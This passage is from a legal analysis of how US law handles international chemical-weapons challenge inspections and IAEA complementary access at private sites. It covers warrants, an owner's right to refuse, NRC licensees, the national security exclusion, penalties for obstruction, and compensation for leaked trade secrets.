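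Hersey and Ventura added that a criminal warrant must describe the place and the things to be seized in detail, but the accuser need only identify a country and a facility. They concluded that an administrative warrant could not be used instead, because *Camara* allows inspections without suspicion when they follow a general plan, and a challenge inspection singles out one building. The search could also be very broad, and the owner might have nothing to do with chemicals. In their view, the judge would have to reject the application or ignore the Constitution.

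The argument about administrative warrants was correct, and the Act now rules them out for challenge inspections. The argument about detail is much weaker, because Part X requires the requesting state to supply a site diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second if possible. The Justice Department also drafts the warrant application and can list nerve agents, their ingredients, munitions, production equipment and the related records without help from abroad.

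The unknown source is a serious problem, but *Gates* suggests a way around it. The police in that case had an anonymous letter accusing an Illinois couple of dealing drugs. The Court thought the letter alone would not have been enough, but it found probable cause because officers had checked the letter's predictions about the couple's travel and most were correct. The FBI could check a foreign accusation the same way, by looking at what the warehouse has bought, who has shipped goods to it and what former employees remember.

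The inspectors' samples might also support the warrant application. A breakdown product of sarin in the drain water outside the fence would be strong evidence, and at an undeclared site it could be available well before the deadline for entry. Samples from a public road probably raise no Fourth Amendment problem, but samples from the owner's land might, so the Justice Department would not want to base its application on those.

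The outcome therefore depends heavily on who makes the accusation. A judge will probably issue the warrant if an ally hands over a detailed intelligence report and the FBI confirms parts of it, but should refuse if a hostile government sends a paragraph citing secret sources and the FBI finds nothing. The procedure works best when the evidence is strong, which is also when it adds least. With good evidence of a nerve agent in an Ohio warehouse, the FBI would want to search the place itself, under an ordinary warrant and without four hours' warning. International inspectors could still reassure other countries about what the FBI had found.

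### What the treaty requires if the judge refuses

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex obliges the inspected country to allow "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" it has regarding property rights or searches and seizures. If the owner refuses consent and a judge refuses a warrant, the United States can argue that it has met this obligation because it cannot lawfully give any access inside the building.

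An accuser could answer that Part X also says the inspected country "shall provide access" within 108 hours. On that view, the constitutional clause can limit what the inspectors see but can't keep them out entirely. The American reading seems better, since a clause about searches and seizures would have little effect if it never covered the refusal of a warrant. But the text doesn't settle the question, and no country may use the clause to hide a violation.

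A country that gives less than full access must also make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern in some other way. Hersey and Ventura were too pessimistic in seeing no alternative except the government's own assurances, which the accuser would hardly believe. The government could show the inspectors shipping and purchase records that it already holds or that the owner volunteers. The inspectors would also have their samples and traffic logs. Part X allows them to view a site from the air if the inspected country agrees, and in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) the Supreme Court held that environmental officials did not search a chemical plant by photographing it from an aircraft.

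Managed access could also bring some owners round. Under the rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected country may:

- cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers,
- limit chemical tests to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present,
- have the inspectors choose a percentage of the buildings or rooms to enter, and
- in exceptional cases, admit only a single inspector to part of the site.

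It must then try to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation, for example by letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. An owner who refused because of a trade secret might accept a visit on these terms. An owner who wants nobody inside can still refuse, and managed access does not let the government overrule him. It only limits what inspectors see after the owner or a judge has allowed them in.

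The constitutional clause closes most of the legal gap by giving the United States a respectable argument that it had not broken the convention. But the accusing state would still have little reason to be satisfied, because clean samples from outside a fence are poor evidence about sealed drums inside a building.

Hersey and Ventura also thought that relying on the clause would be politically disastrous, and this argument is more convincing. The inspectors' final report, which goes to every member, must assess how much access and cooperation they received. Other countries would tend to assume that the United States had something to hide. They asked how Washington would react if Iran turned inspectors away to protect a factory owner's rights. It would plainly suspect a cover-up. American officials could point out that US judges are independent, which is a real difference, but a government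 that controls its courts could copy the procedure and claim the same excuse. The United States would also find its reliance on warrants harder to defend if the president used his separate power to deny an inspection on national security grounds.

### No country has ever requested one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), a July 7 note from the Director-General, states that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. That was still true in February 2026, according to FDD's *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. Hersey and Ventura had cited an estimate of 120 challenge inspections a year. No American judge has had to decide whether a foreign accusation amounts to probable cause, and no owner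 has had to respond to one within four hours.

Countries have often suspected one another of chemical weapons violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, asks why the United States launched an airstrike on Syria in 2018 when it could have requested an inspection. According to FDD, countries hold back mainly because the accused country may refuse the inspection or retaliate with a request of its own.

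The American warrant rule may make the United States slightly more reluctant to request a challenge inspection. If it requested one abroad, it would have to expect a request to inspect an American site in return, and it might then have to explain that a judge had refused the warrant. But the rule can't be the main reason the procedure hasn't been used, because countries with quite different search laws haven't used it against each other either.

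Members have instead relied on ad hoc missions, which the OPCW has used to investigate the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Some of these are technical assistance visits, which a country requests on its own territory when it thinks it has been attacked. Ukraine requested one in 2024 over suspected Russian use of choking agents and tear gas. A government that has asked for inspectors has good reason to help them, so these visits are little help in predicting how a challenge inspection of an unwilling country would go.

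The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, but many members have not made the basic arrangements for them. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated an airport or other point of entry for inspection teams, and 107 had not provided any record of the radio frequencies a team could use. The Director-General warned that a seven-year limit on service makes it hard to keep experienced inspectors, although the OPCW can now rehire some of them.

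The challenge inspection procedure has never been used. Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, partly because, according to FDD, it is concerned that another member could demand a challenge inspection at one of its nuclear sites.

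## Complementary access under the Additional Protocol Implementation Act

Congress modeled the 2006 nuclear statute on the chemical one. Under both, the owner of a private site may refuse inspectors "for any reason or no reason", and officials may then ask a federal judge for a warrant. But the nuclear statute has no challenge inspections and no criminal warrants. Officials apply for the same administrative warrant whether the IAEA chose the site under a general plan or suspects that the owner's report was wrong. In some cases the nuclear statute also lets officials enter without consent or a warrant, which the chemical statute never does.

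### What the IAEA can ask to see

The IAEA's rights depend on the kind of place it wants to visit. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), which recommended the treaty to the full Senate, describes three groups:

- **Nuclear sites, uranium mines, ore plants and some other holdings of nuclear material.** The United States must provide access, though it can restrict what inspectors see.
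- **Laboratories and factories that do related work,** such as fuel-cycle research or centrifuge manufacturing. If the United States cannot provide access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in another way.
- **Any other place the IAEA names,** but only for environmental sampling. The United States may again offer an alternative if it cannot provide access.

The alternative for laboratories and factories is useful when an owner refuses access and a judge won't issue a warrant. BIS can then ask a neighbor to admit the inspectors to an adjacent location, or look for another way to answer the IAEA's question. The United States could defend this much more easily than a refused challenge inspection, because the protocol expressly provides for it.

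The Additional Protocol forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The agency may visit mines and nuclear sites selectively to check for undeclared nuclear material. It may visit a factory or laboratory only to resolve a question about the US declaration or an inconsistency in it.

The IAEA normally has to let the United States respond to such a question before requesting a visit over it. Under *Complementary Access*, part 784 of the Commerce Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS passes the question to the company, which usually has 15 calendar days to answer. The IAEA can skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but the United States has told the IAEA that it foresees no need to do so in a country that openly has nuclear weapons.

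A factory owner will therefore usually know that a report has raised doubts before any inspector asks to visit, though the owner of a uranium mine may not. When the owner has this warning, BIS can use the time before the request to start preparing a warrant application.

### Notice and the four-hour reply

The U.S. Code requires written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge "as soon as possible" after the IAEA makes its request. It has no six-hour target and, unlike the chemical statute, doesn't require notice to both the owner and whoever runs the site. The nuclear notice must state the purpose of the visit, the basis for choosing the location, the planned activities, the expected start and length, and the inspectors' names and titles. Each visit needs a separate notice. (This statute has a drafting slip too: the paragraph on the contents of the notice has a subparagraph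 (A) but no (B).)

BIS largely reused its procedure for Chemical Weapons Convention inspections, including the free advance team. If BIS does not receive consent within four hours, it will seek an administrative warrant.

The timetable is tighter than for most chemical inspections because the IAEA only has to give 24 hours' notice. If BIS forwards the request immediately and the company takes its full four hours to respond, BIS has 20 hours left, compared with 38 at a Schedule 2 chemical plant. If the IAEA asks at 9 a.m. on Monday to visit at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the company refuses at 1 p.m. on Monday, BIS has one afternoon of normal court hours to find a judge. The regulations acknowledge that the advance team may also have trouble getting there in time.

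An owner who consents agrees to open any area, item or record that the inspectors need to carry out the purpose of the visit. The inspectors may look around, use radiation detectors, take nondestructive measurements and examine relevant records. Interviews with staff are not among the listed activities, although consent to a chemical inspection includes them. The owner's opening briefing may last no more than an hour. The inspectors may take away a document, photograph or sample only if the host team agrees.

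The Act excludes from access much the same business data as the chemical statute, "unless required by the Additional Protocol". Under Part 784, the host team leader may open these records after hearing from the company, if access is both appropriate and necessary. Research data that the company has reported on certain declaration forms get no special protection.

Under the Additional Protocol Implementation Act, officials must "seek or have" the owner's consent before entering. The words "or have" arguably allow standing consent at nuclear locations. BIS had read the differently worded 1998 Act as requiring fresh consent for every inspection, so it refused to let chemical companies consent in advance. BIS's rules for nuclear locations also ask for consent after each notice, but standing consent could be valuable where inspectors give only two hours' notice.

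### Two grounds for one warrant

If the owner refuses, the government can apply for an administrative warrant under the U.S. Code, normally ex parte. As in the chemical statute, the affidavit has eight parts. Most concern the protocol: that it is in force, that the location is subject to access, that the purpose and the request fit Article 4, and that the inspectors will stay within Article 6. The government must also list what it wants to search and give the visit's start, expected length and times of day. Unlike for most chemical plants, it doesn't have to show that the visit falls within an annual cap or a maximum length.

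The last part of the affidavit explains how the location came to be chosen. The government must state one of two grounds:

- **Evidence of a bad report.** There is probable cause, "on the basis of specific evidence", to believe that required information about a location is incorrect or incomplete, and that the place to be visited contains evidence of this.
- **A neutral plan.** The choice followed "a reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria".

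These are the two justifications that *Barlow's* allowed for an administrative warrant. The nuclear statute puts both in the same affidavit, whereas the chemical statute separated them.

A hypothetical company, Corwin Tube, makes zirconium tubes for reactor fuel. It reports making about 40,000 tubes a year, but foreign customers' records show that they received 65,000. The IAEA asks about the difference, Corwin's answer doesn't explain it, and the IAEA requests a visit. If Corwin refuses, BIS can give the judge the foreign records and an affidavit saying that the factory's production logs should show the true figure. If the IAEA instead chose a uranium mine at random from the declared mines, BIS would submit the same kind of affidavit, but it would describe the random selection and would not need evidence against the owner.

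Treating suspicion this way was probably acceptable for several reasons. A challenge inspection begins with an allegation about chemical weapons, often of conduct that would be a serious crime, whereas the IAEA checks whether a declaration is correct. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote, in a letter included in the White House's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2002), that the protocol "contains no arms control or disarmament undertakings". The Senate committee likewise thought the IAEA would have little to discover in a country entitled to nuclear weapons. No rival government can name the site, and BIS will arrange a visit to an undeclared location only if the US government agrees.

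A critic might argue that an owner most needs the protection of a criminal warrant when a search is aimed at one suspected company. How much protection the owner loses without one depends on what "probable cause" means in the Act. If it means what it does in criminal cases, the owner loses little, although the evidence need only point to a bad report. If judges apply the looser standard that lower courts have often used for workplace inspections, the owner has noticeably less protection than the target of a challenge inspection. The statute requires "specific evidence", which rules out a hunch but doesn't settle which standard applies.

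The judge's role is also slightly less clear than under the chemical statute. A chemical affidavit must show that the legal requirements are met, whereas most of the nuclear affidavit consists of "stating" them. It is hard to accept that an official could simply assert probable cause, as the literal wording would allow, because the Fourth Amendment leaves that decision to the judge. The Act also requires the government to give the judge "all appropriate information" about why the IAEA chose the location. BIS would therefore be wise to attach the evidence to its affidavit.

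### When neither ground fits

The treaty lets the IAEA request a visit over a "question", which can be much weaker than probable cause. Suppose a satellite image shows a new building at Corwin's factory that the company's report doesn't mention. The IAEA could reasonably ask what the building is for. But the image may not show that the report is wrong, and BIS cannot truthfully swear that the IAEA chose the factory under a neutral plan. Without consent, BIS would then have no statutory basis for a warrant and would have to rely on the treaty's other means, which are available for factories and laboratories.

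The neutral-plan ground for a warrant is also problematic, because the Court in *Barlow's* favored a systematic plan, while the protocol forbids systematic verification of declarations. Choosing a few mines at random could satisfy both, since the choice would be neutral and inspectors wouldn't check every declaration. But unlike the chemical statute, which prescribes a selection method for Schedule 3 plants, the Act doesn't prescribe random selection or any other method. The government would therefore have to explain whatever method the IAEA used.

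The IAEA's choice of a US location might have little to do with doubts about the United States. In a 2002 letter, Ambassador Kenneth Brill told the IAEA that Washington expected the agency to seek access in order to improve safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons. Inspectors might, for example, want to test a technique at a mine with a suitable layout. Choosing a mine for its layout appears neutral because it doesn't single out the owner. But the affidavit must also state that the purpose of the visit is consistent with Article 4, and an owner could object that Article 4 is about verifying US declarations, not practicing for other countries.

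The United States could instead offer the visit under Article 8 of the protocol, which lets it invite the IAEA to additional locations. It would then need the owner's consent or some other legal authority, because the Act provides warrants only for complementary access, which the U.S. Code limits to access under Articles 4 to 6.

### Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensees

Companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such as reactor operators, follow different rules, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as part 75 of the NRC's rules, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*. Part 75 also covers license applicants and companies licensed by states that have taken over some of the NRC's work. It doesn't apply to places that the government has linked to activities or information of direct national security significance.

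Section 75.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *IAEA inspections*, provides that a licensee "shall allow" any inspection or complementary access the NRC has approved. It does not provide for a request for consent, a four-hour reply or a warrant. A licensee that expects a visit to interfere unduly with its work should consult the NRC immediately.

The licensee has some other protections. It must refuse entry to anyone whose IAEA credentials the NRC has not confirmed, and must telephone the NRC within an hour to check them. An NRC employee stays with the inspectors throughout. The licensee can also ask the NRC not to send especially sensitive information to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can examine the information without receiving a copy.

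The phrase "shall allow" in the NRC regulation is hard to reconcile with the right to refuse access under the 2006 Act. The Act gives that right to the owner or operator of "a location" and defines "location" broadly enough to include a licensed reactor. It makes no exception for NRC licensees, and a regulation cannot take away a right that a statute grants.

The government's best argument is that licensees have already consented. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes To Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) required license holders and many applicants to permit IAEA verification. Someone who accepts a license on those terms has arguably given the consent that officials must "seek or have". This argument would be harder to make under the chemical statute, which bars the government from demanding a waiver of constitutional rights in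 return for a federal benefit. The access provisions of the nuclear statute contain no similar ban.

A licensee could reply that the right to refuse "for any reason or no reason" means little if the government can withhold a license from anyone who might exercise that right. The NRC issued its rule without inviting public comment on the point, explaining that it was only codifying obligations that a treaty or statute had already fixed. That explanation accounts for the US promise to give the IAEA access, but not for the statute's right to refuse.

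President Bush's 2008 executive order suggests that its drafters expected the NRC to rely on its licensing powers. The order expressly authorizes Commerce to obtain warrants for locations under Commerce's rules, but gives the NRC no such power. To get a warrant, the commission would have to rely on a general clause that lets agencies carry out necessary functions not assigned elsewhere, presumably with the Attorney General's help. A reactor operator has a strong reason to cooperate with the agency that controls its license, so the conflict may never reach a court.

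### Entry at two hours' notice

IAEA inspectors at a nuclear site for an ordinary inspection may want to look inside another building. Article 4.b(ii) of the protocol lets the agency request this with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The short notice makes it harder to hide or move anything, but it also makes it almost impossible to ask for consent, wait for a refusal and then get a warrant.

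In these cases the Act allows entry "without obtaining either a warrant or consent", but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". The exception therefore removes only the Act's own requirement to seek consent, and officials still need a constitutional basis for entering without a warrant.

An emergency would justify entry without a warrant or consent. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), which defended an earlier chemical weapons bill, described consent or a warrant as necessary "absent exigent circumstances". But an inspector's wish to see another building is not normally an emergency, so the government would usually need a different argument, which would depend on who operates the site.

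The two-hour rule applies only within a "site", the area the United States has marked out around a nuclear facility. The NRC ties short-notice access to sites that the IAEA has selected from a US list of eligible facilities. Most operators of these sites are therefore likely to be NRC licensees or contractors running government facilities. BIS's rules require at least 24 hours' notice, so an ordinary equipment factory should never face a visit on two hours' notice.

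The government can normally admit inspectors to facilities it owns. At a licensed reactor, it could rely on the license terms or on the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court did not include nuclear power among the four industries it listed in *Patel*, but few businesses pose a clearer danger to the public or face closer supervision. The government could also show that warrantless entry is necessary, since two hours' notice leaves no time to get a warrant. That argument is much stronger here than it would have been for chemical inspections. The inspectors' discretion weakens the government's case, because they can ask to see any place on the site. Even so, a court would probably uphold the visit, given the limits in Article 6 and the NRC escort.

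The difficult case is an ordinary business inside the site boundary. The NRC describes short-notice access as covering all buildings on a selected site. One of those buildings might house a private tenant that repairs office equipment and has no nuclear license. Renting space near a reactor doesn't make the tenant a nuclear business, so the government would probably need consent or a warrant, and two hours' notice rarely leaves enough time to get a warrant.

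The exception is therefore most useful where the government already had good arguments for entering, and of little use against an ordinary business that objects. The United States can reduce the problem by drawing site boundaries narrowly or asking tenants for standing consent. A successful challenge by a tenant would do limited damage to the Act, because a court could find that one entry unlawful without striking down the exception, which by its terms goes no further than the Constitution allows.

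### The national security exclusion

Article 1.b of the protocol contains the national security exclusion. The United States can use it to leave a location out of its declaration, and again when inspectors ask for access. The federal agency responsible for the secret decides whether to use it, and the IAEA has no right to an explanation. Brill's letter told the IAEA to expect "full and repeated use" of these powers.

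Only the government can invoke the exclusion, and only for national security. Linton Brooks, who then headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, told senators that it was not a "national inconvenience exemption". A company cannot use it to avoid paperwork or protect a trade secret.

Unlike the president's power to block a chemical inspection, the nuclear exclusion is part of the treaty, which the IAEA's board approved. The United States can therefore invoke the exclusion without violating the treaty, but it has this right only because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes it as a nuclear-weapon state.

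Congress added its own checks in the U.S. Code. At least 60 days before giving the IAEA a declaration, the president must send Congress a list of the places to be declared. The president must also certify that agencies with national security interests have examined each place. At least every five years, the government must reassess whether inspections could expose secrets at the declared places.

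### Managed access and limits on inspectors

Private owners get more help from managed access. Article 7 lets any country with an Additional Protocol restrict a visit to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that could help someone build nuclear weapons. Article 1.c gives the United States a separate right to manage access for national security, for example where civilian and military work take place at the same installation.

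The host team uses much the same techniques as in a challenge inspection, such as covering equipment and logging off computers. If these stop the IAEA from achieving its purpose, the team must make every reasonable effort to find another way to achieve it. An owner who wants to settle these details beforehand can ask the government to negotiate a site-specific arrangement with the IAEA. As with a chemical facility agreement, the owner can still refuse consent afterward.

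Environmental sampling has tighter limits because a wipe of dust can reveal what materials were handled in a building, sometimes years earlier. BIS won't seek access for sampling at a location until the president has reported to Congress a decision to permit it. The United States has also said it will use the national security exclusion to block such sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site.

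The restriction on sampling also protects undeclared places with no known link to a declared site. The protocol gives the IAEA a right to visit these places only for sampling, so until the president permits sampling, the agency has almost no way to insist on entering a private warehouse that it merely finds suspicious.

The rules are stricter still for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a region. The IAEA's board must first approve the method, and the IAEA must consult the United States. BIS treats this sampling as a form of complementary access, but it falls under Article 9 of the Protocol, outside the Act's definition of that term. A landowner who refused could therefore argue that the Act does not provide for a warrant.

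The Act also bars nationals of any country that the State Department has designated a state sponsor of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out these inspections. This shouldn't cause a dispute with the IAEA, because the protocol lets the United States reject an inspector within three months of learning that the agency's board has approved that person. US officials must accompany the inspectors at all times. The chemical statute requires one of these officials to be an FBI agent for nearly every OPCW team, but the Act's access rules have no such requirement. This makes the visit look less like a criminal investigation, so an administrative warrant based on suspicion is a little easier to defend.

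### The two statutes compared

| | Chemical statute (1998) | Nuclear statute (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the inspectorate | 24 to 120 hours for routine inspections; 12 hours for a challenge inspection | 24 hours; two hours or less for some visits within nuclear sites |
| Notice to the owner | Within six hours if possible for routine inspections; at "any appropriate time" for a challenge | As soon as possible |
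| Reply to BIS | Four hours | Four hours; NRC licensees follow separate rules |
| Grounds for a warrant | OPCW selection rules for routine inspections; probable cause of a violation for a challenge | Probable cause that a report is wrong or incomplete, or a neutral general plan |
| Type of warrant | Administrative for routine inspections; criminal for a challenge | Administrative on either ground |
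| Entry without consent or a warrant | No exception in the Act | At two hours' notice or less, if the Fourth Amendment permits |
| National security | President may deny an inspection, possibly in breach of the treaty | Exclusion written into the treaty |
| Business data | Prices, personnel, research and similar data excluded unless the treaty requires access | Much the same list and the same qualification |
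| Samples | May not leave the United States for analysis | No environmental sampling until the president reports a decision to permit it |

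## What happens when an owner refuses, and how often it has happened

On a quick reading, both statutes seem to let owners refuse an inspection and also make refusal punishable by fines and prison. An owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", but the U.S. Code also makes it unlawful for anyone "willfully to fail or refuse to permit entry or inspection", and the nuclear statute has a similar ban.

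The contradiction mostly disappears because each ban covers only access that the statute has "authorized".

### When a refusal becomes an offense

Under section 305 of the 1998 Act, the government can enter for a routine or challenge inspection if the owner consents. If the owner refuses, the government "shall first obtain" a warrant. Officials have no authority to enter until they have it, so an owner who keeps them out before then is not blocking an authorized inspection. In the earlier example of Tillbrook Chemical, the manager's refusal on Wednesday is lawful, but she commits an offense if she keeps the inspectors out on Monday, after the judge has signed the warrant.

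The ban applies to inspections authorized by the Act, and the Act does not allow entry on the State Department's approval alone. A government lawyer could argue that an inspection is "authorized" even before the owner answers the request for consent, because the State Department must authorize every OPCW inspection in advance. But that reading would punish people for insisting on a warrant, which the Supreme Court ruled out in *Camara*, and courts generally avoid reading a statute in a way that makes it unconstitutional when another reasonable reading exists.

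Official statements support the later starting point but do not specify exactly when liability begins. During the 1999 rulemaking, a company worried that withholding consent might count as willfully delaying an inspection, because the government would have to spend time getting a warrant. The Bureau of Export Administration replied that the concern was not well founded, because the Act lets owners withhold consent for any reason. For challenge inspections, the Bureau of Industry and Security provides that an inspection without consent will follow the terms of a criminal warrant "issued under the authority of the Act". The bureau's penalty rules do not specify when liability begins either, since they repeat the words of the statute.

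Consent authorizes an inspection just as a warrant does, so a supervisor who hides drums from inspectors while the company's consent is in force can commit the offense even if no warrant exists. The bureau's statement that withdrawing consent is lawful "in most circumstances" fits this reading. Openly withdrawing consent ends the government's authority to be there, but stalling while claiming to cooperate does not. An owner who decides to withdraw consent should therefore tell the host team leader clearly before blocking access.

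The ban applies to "any person", which could include a security guard or a protester blocking the road as well as the owner. It covers only what the warrant covers, so Tillbrook's manager faces no penalty for keeping the unlisted shed locked.

Refusals are harder to judge under the nuclear statute's exception for entry on two hours' notice, because the exception applies only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. A business that rents space on a nuclear site and turns inspectors away commits an offense only if the entry would have been constitutional. The tenant has two hours to decide whether it would be, and even Supreme Court justices might disagree on the answer. Because a refusal must be willful to be an offense, a tenant who honestly believed the entry was unlawful should have some protection, though a court would have to decide how much.

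### Records and questions

An owner has a right to refuse entry to the premises, but not to refuse paperwork. Both statutes make it unlawful to willfully fail to keep required records or file required reports. Under the chemical regulations, the reporting duty includes answering BIS when another country has asked the United States to clear up a suspicion. The Bureau of Export Administration confirmed in 1999 that a willful refusal to answer would be a violation.

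The chemical statute's rule on showing records to officials is oddly worded. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Provisions* page, the offense is refusing access to a record "that is exempt from disclosure under this Act". Taken literally, this makes it an offense to withhold confidential records but not ordinary ones. Congress presumably meant that confidentiality is no excuse for withholding a record.

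The two agencies that enforce the rule have handled the problem differently. The State Department's version, *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), keeps the statutory wording. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement* rules extend the offense to any record the Act or the regulations require a company to keep. This change is sensible, but a company facing a penalty over a record that isn't confidential could argue that an agency cannot enlarge an offense Congress defined. The 2006 nuclear statute avoids this problem by covering any record that the regulations require a company to show the government.

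An owner who refuses an inspection may therefore still have to give US officials some of the records the inspectors wanted. *Patel* also applies to demands for records, so the owner must normally have a chance to get the demand reviewed before facing a penalty. A company that objects would be sensible to say so in writing and ask for this review.

### Fines and prison terms

Both statutes set a basic civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation for blocking an authorized inspection, with each day counting as a separate violation. The maximums have since risen with inflation, and the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the current ones.

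| | Chemical statute | Nuclear statute |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an authorized inspection | $25,000 a day in the statute; now $48,119 | $25,000 a day in the statute; now $39,106 |
| Records and reporting violations | $5,000 in the statute; now $9,624 | $25,000 in the statute; now $39,106 |
| Maximum prison term | One year | Five years |
| Who makes the final agency decision | Secretary of State | Head of the agency that enforces the rule |

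The maximum penalty for blocking a chemical inspection is higher than the nuclear one because it has been adjusted for eight more years of inflation. Both amounts date from 2025. Agencies normally raise them every January, but a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing the October 2025 price data needed for the 2026 adjustment. The White House budget office therefore told agencies to keep the old amounts, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains. A company could easily miss the increases because the nuclear rule in the eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings* still gives the maximum as $25,000, as do BIS's own rules for chemical inspections.

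The length of the warrant limits the total daily penalties. Tillbrook's warrant runs from the morning of March 8 to the afternoon of March 10. After that, there is no authorized inspection to block unless the government gets another warrant. If the manager keeps the gate locked throughout, the civil penalty can reach three times $48,119, or $144,357. A company with a valuable secret process might rather pay that than let inspectors in.

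The criminal penalties are harder to treat as a business expense, because a manager can go to prison. Under the chemical statute, a person who knowingly commits the offense faces up to a year in prison. The nuclear statute's maximum is five years, which makes the offense a felony, and federal law generally allows felony fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, or more if the gain or loss from the crime was large. It's hard to see why blocking the IAEA should be so much more serious than blocking the OPCW, since the chemical statute deals with suspected weapons, while the IAEA is checking the declarations of a country that openly has nuclear weapons.

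BIS can take away a company's export privileges under the chemical rules only after a conviction for a chemical weapons crime, such as making or possessing a chemical weapon, so it cannot impose this penalty just because a company blocked an inspection.

### How the government imposes a civil penalty

BIS's Office of Export Enforcement investigates suspected violations of the chemical statute. It may first send the company a letter warning of a charge and offering a chance to settle. If the case goes ahead, the State Department issues a formal notice with a proposed order, and the company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

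The deadline for asking differs between the two agencies' regulations. State's gives the company 15 days from the date of the notice, as the statute does, but BIS's gives it 15 business days from the postmark, which is about a week longer. The shorter deadline is safer to follow, since missing the deadline makes the order final and leaves no appeal.

At the hearing, the judge decides whether a violation more likely than not occurred. In setting the amount of the penalty, the judge considers the seriousness of the violation, the company's record, its ability to pay and how much it was to blame, among other things. The Secretary of State then has 30 days to change the decision, and the company has 30 days after the final order to take the case to a federal appeals court.

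Giving the State Department the last word before the courts is somewhat awkward. As the US National Authority, the department also has to explain to the OPCW why inspectors couldn't get in, so it has an interest in showing that the company was at fault. The appeals court is the main safeguard against this conflict of interest.

The nuclear procedure is similar, except that the administrative judge only recommends a decision, and the head of the agency has 60 days to alter it.

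### Court orders

Fines come too late to save an inspection that lasts 24 hours, so the government can act faster by asking a federal district court to order the company to stop blocking the inspectors. A company that defies the order risks contempt of court. Even if its owner is willing to pay a $144,357 fine to keep a secret, a judge can set contempt fines high enough to make a large company give in.

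Both statutes also let a court compel any action that the statute or the treaty requires. Courts should not let the government use this power to avoid getting a warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the United States to admit inspectors, but that duty falls on the US government, not on the owner. Congress also dealt with unwilling owners specifically in section 305, so a general power to enforce the Act is a poor basis for avoiding the warrant requirement, one of the Act's central protections.

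Owners might also try to use the same provision, since the chemical statute does not name who may sue, while the nuclear statute reserves these lawsuits for the heads of the responsible agencies. An owner could argue that a court can compel the government to do what the Act requires of it, such as giving proper written notice. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because judges are reluctant to find a private right to sue that Congress didn't spell out, and the State Department's regulation describes the power as belonging to the United States.

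Filing for bankruptcy doesn't help an owner keep inspectors out either. It normally freezes legal proceedings against a company, but the 1998 Act exempted the government's enforcement of its regulatory powers under the convention. The freeze still applies to collecting a money judgment.

### Contesting a warrant

The judge normally hears only the government before issuing a warrant, so an owner's first chance to object in court comes afterward. Section 305 has no procedure for objecting, but it doesn't prohibit objections. Companies have long asked judges to cancel workplace safety warrants they thought defective. The owner of a chemical plant could do the same, for example by showing that production was below the inspection threshold or that the plant had already had its two inspections for the year.

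Time is the main difficulty. If the judge signs on Friday for an inspection on Monday, the owner has a weekend to read the warrant, find the error and reach the judge. Nothing in the Act suspends the warrant while the judge considers the objection, so if the judge has not ruled when the inspectors arrive, the owner has to decide whether to let them in.

An owner who believes a warrant is invalid can keep the inspectors out and argue in defense that the Act never authorized the inspection. If the judge disagrees, the owner has committed the offense, though having had a serious legal argument should at least reduce the penalty. The safer choice is to admit the inspectors, object in writing and go to court later. This avoids the penalty but lets the inspectors see whatever the owner was trying to protect.

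The right to challenge the chemical statute's constitutionality in court is useful to an owner who thinks Congress should not have allowed administrative warrants for foreign inspectors at all. It is much less useful to an owner who accepts the law but believes BIS miscounted the year's inspections, because that complaint is about the warrant, not the Act. The nuclear statute's enforcement provisions contain no equivalent right, so an owner there has to rely on the general powers of the federal courts.

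An owner who refuses therefore has more bargaining power before the warrant than after it, which is another reason to send BIS any factual objection with the refusal.

### Getting paid for a lost secret

An owner who admits inspectors under protest can seek compensation under the 1998 Act if a secret leaks. Before suing the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, the owner must give the State Department at least a year's notice. The department must use that year to seek redress through diplomacy and other means. The wait doesn't count toward the deadline for suing.

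Suppose Tillbrook has an unusual catalyst, and 18 months after the inspection a foreign competitor starts selling a product that could hardly be made without it. The Act requires the court to consider whether similar technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time of the inspection, how valuable the secret was, and whether the information was available from other sources. The timing alone wouldn't prove that an inspector leaked the secret, but together with evidence that an inspector had studied the catalyst, it might shift the burden of proof to the government.

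Under the Act, an owner can also sue in a district court for money damages if US officials or OPCW inspectors violate the owner's constitutional rights or commit an ordinary civil wrong such as trespass. The United States cannot defend itself in these cases by claiming sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects a government from being sued without its permission. An owner can also sue the foreign company or individual that obtained the secret.

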